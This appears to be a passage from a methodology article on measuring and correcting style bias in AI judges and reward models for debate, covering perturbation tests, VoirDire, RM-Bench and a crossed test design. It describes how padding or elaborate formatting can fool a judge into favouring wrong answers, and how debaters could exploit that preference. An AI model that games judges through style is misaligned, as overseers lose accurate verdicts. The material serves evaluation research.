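With typos, Llama changed 11% of its "neither" verdicts to verdicts for a person, but only 0.1% of its verdicts for a person to "neither". It also switched from one person to the other more than 150 times, which the table doesn't show. Anyone using Llama to measure social bias would have found more bias in the misspelt responses, although the typos added no biased claims. GPT-5.4 changed far fewer verdicts, and the small imbalance in its row could be due to chance.

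Ryu and colleagues designed the noise to preserve the meaning, but no human checked that it did. In their heaviest setting, "we don't have any information" becomes "wee donh havf any information". A judge that fails to recognise "donh" may miss the denial and think the response does point to someone. So some verdicts may have changed because the noise hid evidence the judge needed.

Judging the same text twice can't reveal this kind of error, because the unchanged text contains no noise. A control like the neutral note that Lukassen and colleagues added can, if it disturbs the text about as much as the rewrite does. For added confidence, it could be a neutral paraphrase by the same AI model. The effect of the feature is then

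$$\Delta_{\text{feature}}=\Delta_{\text{rewrite}}-\Delta_{\text{control}}.$$

If the confident version of the painting argument shifts the log-odds by 0.60 and a neutral paraphrase shifts them by 0.25, confidence accounts for the remaining 0.35. The paraphrase has to preserve the content too, so it needs the same checks as the confident version.

Testers should match the two versions by how much of the text changed. When Ryu and colleagues set every kind of noise to 30%, removing punctuation and capitals altered 16% of the tokens, while typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation together altered 47%.

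## Combining known answers with controlled rewording

A perturbation test measures only how much style affects the judge's verdicts, even when the rewording leaves the content intact. A known-answer test measures accuracy, but an adjustment can do well on it by exploiting how the questions were constructed. Running both tests on the same arguments catches many flawed adjustments that would pass one test alone.

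### Bad adjustments that pass one test

An adjustment can pass any perturbation test without making verdicts accurate. For example, an adjustment could discard the judge's probability and give every win to the side that spoke first. Adding padding or headings would then flip no verdicts and the mean shift would be exactly zero, but the verdicts would be right only as often as the true side spoke first. A more realistic case is an AI judge whose verdicts depend mostly on its prior for the question and very little on the debate. Its verdicts will hardly change whether someone restyles the arguments or improves them.

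The opposite failure is a rule that always picks the shorter side. This rule is right every time if the testers padded the wrong side of every debate. A perturbation test exposes it, because padding the winning side until it is longer always reverses the verdict.

Changing the content as well as the style helps detect a judge that ignores its input. Besides reformatting responses, Dev and colleagues rewrite some to clearly break the grading rules while keeping the topic and structure. A good judge should change its verdict on these and keep it on the reformatted ones. In their tests on records of AI agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the expected verdict on 15 of 16 records edited to follow the rules but only 11 of 16 edited to break them. A judge that overlooks violations can keep the same verdict after reformatting without having assessed the content correctly. These edits are also hard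 to automate, and people had to correct 14 of the 16 rule-breaking records before use.

### What each test contributes

A simple model relates the two tests. Let $m$ be the right side's lead in log-odds when the judge weighs content alone. It is negative when the judge finds the wrong side's content more convincing. Let $\gamma$ be the bonus a side gets for having a given style when its opponent lacks it, and assume it is positive.

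Removing the bonus corrects a verdict when only the wrong side has the style and $m$ is between 0 and $\gamma$. It spoils a verdict when only the right side has the style and $m$ is between $-\gamma$ and 0, because there the style was rescuing the judge from its own misreading. If only the right side has the style in a share $a$ of debates, and only the wrong side in a share $c$, then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=c\,\Pr(0<m<\gamma)-a\,\Pr(-\gamma<m<0).$$

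A perturbation test estimates $\gamma$, which sets the width of both ranges. It can't supply the two probabilities or the two shares, because those depend on which side is right. Known answers supply them. (In the earlier example of a gain that turned into a loss, the probabilities were 15% and 10%.)

When $a$ and $c$ are equal, removing the bonus helps as long as the judge's close calls on content favour the right side more often than the wrong one. This condition is easy to meet, so a correction of the right size should usually help when style is unrelated to truth. The formula assumes that $m$ has the same distribution whichever side has the style. This may not be true of real debates.

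### The same content in two renderings

Verdicts alone can't determine $\gamma$ when every argument has its own quality, but they can when the same content appears in two styles. Xu and colleagues built pools from lists of statements about the Moon, with each list in a terse and an elaborate form. The two forms share one quality parameter, which cancels when the judge compares them. Each pool in the main study had 30 texts, two for each of 15 lists.

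Comparisons between different lists also provide information about $\gamma$. If the judge compares an elaborate A with a terse B, and then a terse A with an elaborate B, the difference in log-odds is

$$(\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma)-(\theta_A-\theta_B-\gamma)=2\gamma.$$

Four open-weight judges each assessed six such pools, for a total of 20,880 verdicts. The shared parameter made $\gamma$ estimable in all 24 pools.

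The researchers also varied the size of the pool. The evidence in this table is the change in log-likelihood as $\gamma$ moves up to 1 away from its estimate. The last column converts it to an approximate standard error, treating the verdicts as independent:

| Lists, each in two forms | Comparisons | Evidence about $\gamma$, in nats | Approximate standard error of $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 10.8 | 0.22 |
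| 15 | 870 | 30.8 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 2,450 | 75.3 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 6,320 | 172.7 | 0.05 |

With 40 lists, the estimate is precise enough to use, but a precise coefficient doesn't make the correction worthwhile. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had one of the most firmly estimated coefficients, which moved only from −1.23 to −1.21 when the penalty on large qualities became 25 times as strong. This judge's verdicts depended on little except elaboration, which made the estimate firm but left almost no judgment of quality for an adjustment to recover.

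A precise coefficient also doesn't show that the preference is an error. If the longer side is right in 70% of debates, a judge who can't fully check the arguments would be sensible to give that side a log-odds bonus of $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. Padding will fool this judge, so paired renderings will measure the bonus accurately. But subtracting it would make the judge less accurate as long as the debaters keep writing as they do now.

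### VoirDire

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, use paired rewrites to correct a whole panel of AI judges, then compare the panel's conclusions with labelled data. The method takes its name from the questioning of prospective jurors and has four steps:

1. Rewrite some of the texts in ways that should not affect their quality, for example more concisely or without lists.
2. Have every judge score both versions, and record the changes in a vector $\Delta$ with one entry per judge.
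3. Reduce, or damp, the combinations of scores that rewriting moves most.
4. Choose weights for the judges and add up the damped scores.

The third step begins by averaging over all $M$ pairs of versions:

$$\bar G=\frac1M\sum\Delta\Delta^{\top},\qquad \tilde x=x-\alpha\,\frac{\bar G x}{\lambda_{\max}(\bar G)}.$$

The matrix $\bar G$ records which judges' scores move under rewriting and which move together. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, measures the movement in the most sensitive direction. The vector $x$ holds the judges' scores for one text, and $\tilde x$ holds the damped scores. Damping leaves the scores unchanged when $\alpha=0$. When $\alpha=1$, it removes their component in the most sensitive direction and reduces the components in other directions in proportion to their sensitivity.

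The weights $w$ then maximise

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(w^{\top}\tilde x)}{w^{\top}\bar G w+\rho\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

The numerator is large when the combined score distinguishes between texts, and the first term in the denominator is large when rewriting changes that score. The constant $\rho$ limits how much the sensitivity penalty influences the weights.

If padding raises one judge's score by 2 and leaves a second judge's unchanged, full damping removes the first judge's score and the panel relies on the second. But if padding raises both scores by 2, the direction most sensitive to padding is the panel's average, which also reflects the judges' agreement about quality, so damping shrinks the style effect and the quality signal together. The method therefore needs judges who differ in how strongly they respond to style relative to quality, and it can't remove a bias they all share equally.

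Shin and Sala tested panels of small open-weight models on 12 datasets. The six with two possible answers are closest to debate:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Best rival method | VoirDire | Damping $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes | 0.596 | 0.646 | 0.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | Better and worse responses in a benchmark | 0.605 | 0.658 | 1 |
| HelpSteer3 | Human preferences | 0.592 | 0.610 | 0.5 |
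| MT-Bench | Human preferences | 0.613 | 0.624 | 0.1 |
| LIAR2 | Fact-checkers' ratings of political claims | 0.678 | 0.686 | 0.1 |
| CivilComments | Human ratings of toxicity | 0.747 | 0.739 | 0 |

VoirDire beat every rival on five of these and on all six datasets with numerical scores. The RewardBench 2 result is the most relevant to debate, because that dataset's labels depend less on taste than votes do. VoirDire did slightly worse than the best rival on CivilComments. On that dataset and two of the numerical ones, using no damping matched the labels best, so any benefit came from the weights.

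These gains depend on labelled validation data, which Shin and Sala used to choose among 12 to 53 kinds of rewrite per dataset and to set $\alpha$ and $\rho$, though generating the rewrites requires no labels. They split each dataset at random five times and chose one configuration by its average validation result. With 15% of the items used for validation each time, about 48% of the test items in any one split were validation items in at least one other. They therefore used some labels both to choose the configuration and to score it. This overlap is unlikely to explain gains of 5 points, but it could account for much of the 0.8-point gain on LIAR2.

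The rewrites on preference data also include swapping the two responses. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting for response order, which could be done more simply by reading each pair in both orders.

Some rewrites changed more than style. Shin and Sala's automatic checks require a rewrite to keep the same numbers, the same count of negations and enough of the original words. One Yelp review says "I love the outside patio and bar area", but the concise version, which passed the checks, calls the patio and bar "nice". That change lost evidence about the reviewer's star rating, which the judges were supposed to infer. The average error on Yelp still fell from 0.694 to 0.508 stars, so damping must have removed more noise than evidence there.

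A separate experiment tested style changes that were not used for calibration. It used answers that GPT-4 had rewritten with emoji and rich formatting or with invented references. When VoirDire was calibrated on rewrites of the same kind for other questions, the average change in the panel's score was 0.304 for formatting and 0.234 for references. The best rival scored 0.418 and 0.286. Shin and Sala then calibrated it on related changes, such as numbered points or a fake footnote, and report how much of the improvement remained:

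| Calibrated on | Improvement kept on rich formatting | Improvement kept on invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Three formatting changes | 72–81% | 91–103% |
| Three appeals to authority | 60–75% | 98–101% |

These percentages measure improvement over a method based on principal components, which was the most sensitive to formatting, with an average change of 1.283. Keeping 72% of the improvement leaves a change of about 0.58, whereas averaging the judges' scores gives 0.506. By this calculation, only one of the six calibrations beats a plain average on rich formatting, although all six do on invented references. The experiment had no correct answers to compare scores against, so it can't show whether the panel became more accurate on unfamiliar styles.

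### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, combines known answers and controlled styles more directly. It illustrates the problem with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct description and 4.47 to one that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a vague closing phrase to the wrong description raised its score to 4.66, a much larger change than the error had made.

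RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. GPT-4o rewrote the detailed, formatted responses as plain text and then summarised them, so each response exists in three styles. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, the styles match in the three Normal ones, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in the three Hard ones.

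The best reward model of 2024 averaged 70.1% and scored 46.6% on Hard, worse than guessing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a model trained on about 40 million preference pairs averaged 96.0% and scored 93.5% on Hard. That model resists style because of better training data, with no correction after judging. The best system in *Skill-RM* (2026) averaged 91.5%.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, provide a real example of over-correction. They reduced a reward model's reliance on length by giving some of its training pairs more weight and others less. This happens before judging, unlike a style adjustment, but RM-Bench can score the result in the same way. They compared their method with a cruder one that set the weights by length alone:

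| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Half the gap between Easy and Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 21.2 |
| Best Skywork-Reward-V2 model | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 2.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, before correction | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 66.5 | 22.8 |
| After their correction | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 65.7 | 9.9 |
| After correction by length alone | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 61.7 | −12.9 |

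The last column measures how strongly style pulls verdicts towards the more elaborate response. Correcting for length alone raised Hard accuracy by 30 points, so a test made only of Hard pairs would have shown a large improvement. But the correction reversed the bias and lowered average accuracy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 also fell, from 74.0% to 64.6%.

Wang and colleagues' method more than halved sensitivity to style, but average accuracy on a balanced test stayed about the same. Over five training runs, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The method would still help wherever the wrong answer is usually the more elaborate one. Wang and colleagues also used RM-Bench to set the training weights, so these scores are not an independent test of the method.

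The worst damage was on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these questions is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, so length often helps tell them apart. Easy accuracy on these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse response was a short refusal. Restoring the normal weight of those pairs raised accuracy to 83.0%. A debate could have the same asymmetry if one side has to explain a mechanism and the other only has to deny it.

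RM-Bench doesn't hold content perfectly fixed either. GPT-4o's summaries cut its general-knowledge responses from about 400 tokens to 40, which must remove some evidence and could remove the planted mistake. Incorrect detailed responses in that category are also about 16% longer than correct ones, so even the Normal pairs differ somewhat in length.

### A crossed design for debates

Debates need only two styles, plain and styled. For each question with a known answer, the testers would proceed as follows:

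1. Run the debate twice, with the true side opening once and the false side opening once.
2. Have the same AI model produce a plain and a styled version of each side's speeches, so that both versions share its habits. (RATE rewrites texts twice for the same reason.)
3. Check that the content of the versions matches.
4. Combine the versions into four pairings: both sides plain, both styled, only the true side styled, and only the false side styled.
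5. Have the judge assess all four pairings in both speaking orders, and average the log-odds over the two orders.

This makes eight debates per question. Restyling finished speeches keeps the rebuttals relevant, since each still answers the same points.

Let $L_T$ be the log-odds for the true side when only that side is styled, and $L_F$ the same quantity when only the false side is. In the simple model above,

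$$\gamma=\frac{L_T-L_F}{2},\qquad m=\frac{L_T+L_F}{2}.$$

This is the same calculation as in Xu and colleagues' comparisons between lists. The other two pairings check the model, because it predicts log-odds of $m$ whether both sides are plain or both are styled. If the true side does better when both are styled, the layout may be helping the judge follow the reasoning. A style adjustment can't reproduce or remove that benefit, since the two sides have equal amounts of style.

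The table gives invented accuracies for several possible outcomes:

| Verdicts | Both plain | Both styled | Only true side styled | Only false side styled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 74% | 72% | 86% | 52% | 71.0% |
| Adjusted: improvement | 74% | 72% | 74% | 72% | 73.0% |
| Adjusted: over-correction | 74% | 72% | 56% | 80% | 70.5% |
| Adjusted: no effect on accuracy | 74% | 72% | 76% | 62% | 71.0% |
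| First speaker always wins | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50.0% |
| Plainer side always wins, raw verdict if equal | 74% | 72% | 0% | 100% | 61.5% |

An adjustment counts as an improvement only if it raises average accuracy and narrows the gap between the two mixed pairings. If the gap clearly reverses, the adjustment has over-corrected, even if the average rises, because debaters would then gain by avoiding the style. In the row with no effect on accuracy, the judge is less sensitive to style but makes as many mistakes as before. The two rules from the start of this section could each pass one test, but neither qualifies as an improvement.

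The testers also need enough questions. With 200 questions, the improvement in the table could come from 40 verdicts that became correct and 24 that became wrong, which gives a p-value of about 0.06 on McNemar's test. With 400 questions and the same rates, the p-value would be about 0.006. A nonsignificant change is also weak evidence that the adjustment has no effect. If 64 verdicts flip in a 200-question test, the average accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points.

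Before the judge sees any of the debates, the testers should fix:

- the style features and their coefficients, estimated on other questions
- the rewriting prompt and the standard for deciding that two versions have the same content
- the judge, its prompt and the treatment of ties
- the smallest gain in average accuracy worth having, and the number of questions needed to detect it
- the largest reversed gap they will accept before calling the result an over-correction

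If one version of an argument fails the content check, the testers should drop the whole question, so that all four pairings still cover the same questions. The people checking content should not know how the judge voted, or they may be stricter with rewrites that produced inconvenient verdicts.

The four pairings deliberately make style unrelated to truth, so they can't show whether style is useful evidence in ordinary debates. The testers should therefore also have the judge assess the original, unreworded debates. If an adjustment raises accuracy in the four pairings but lowers it in the originals, debaters could exploit the judge's style preference, but with the current debaters that preference still helps the judge find the right answer.
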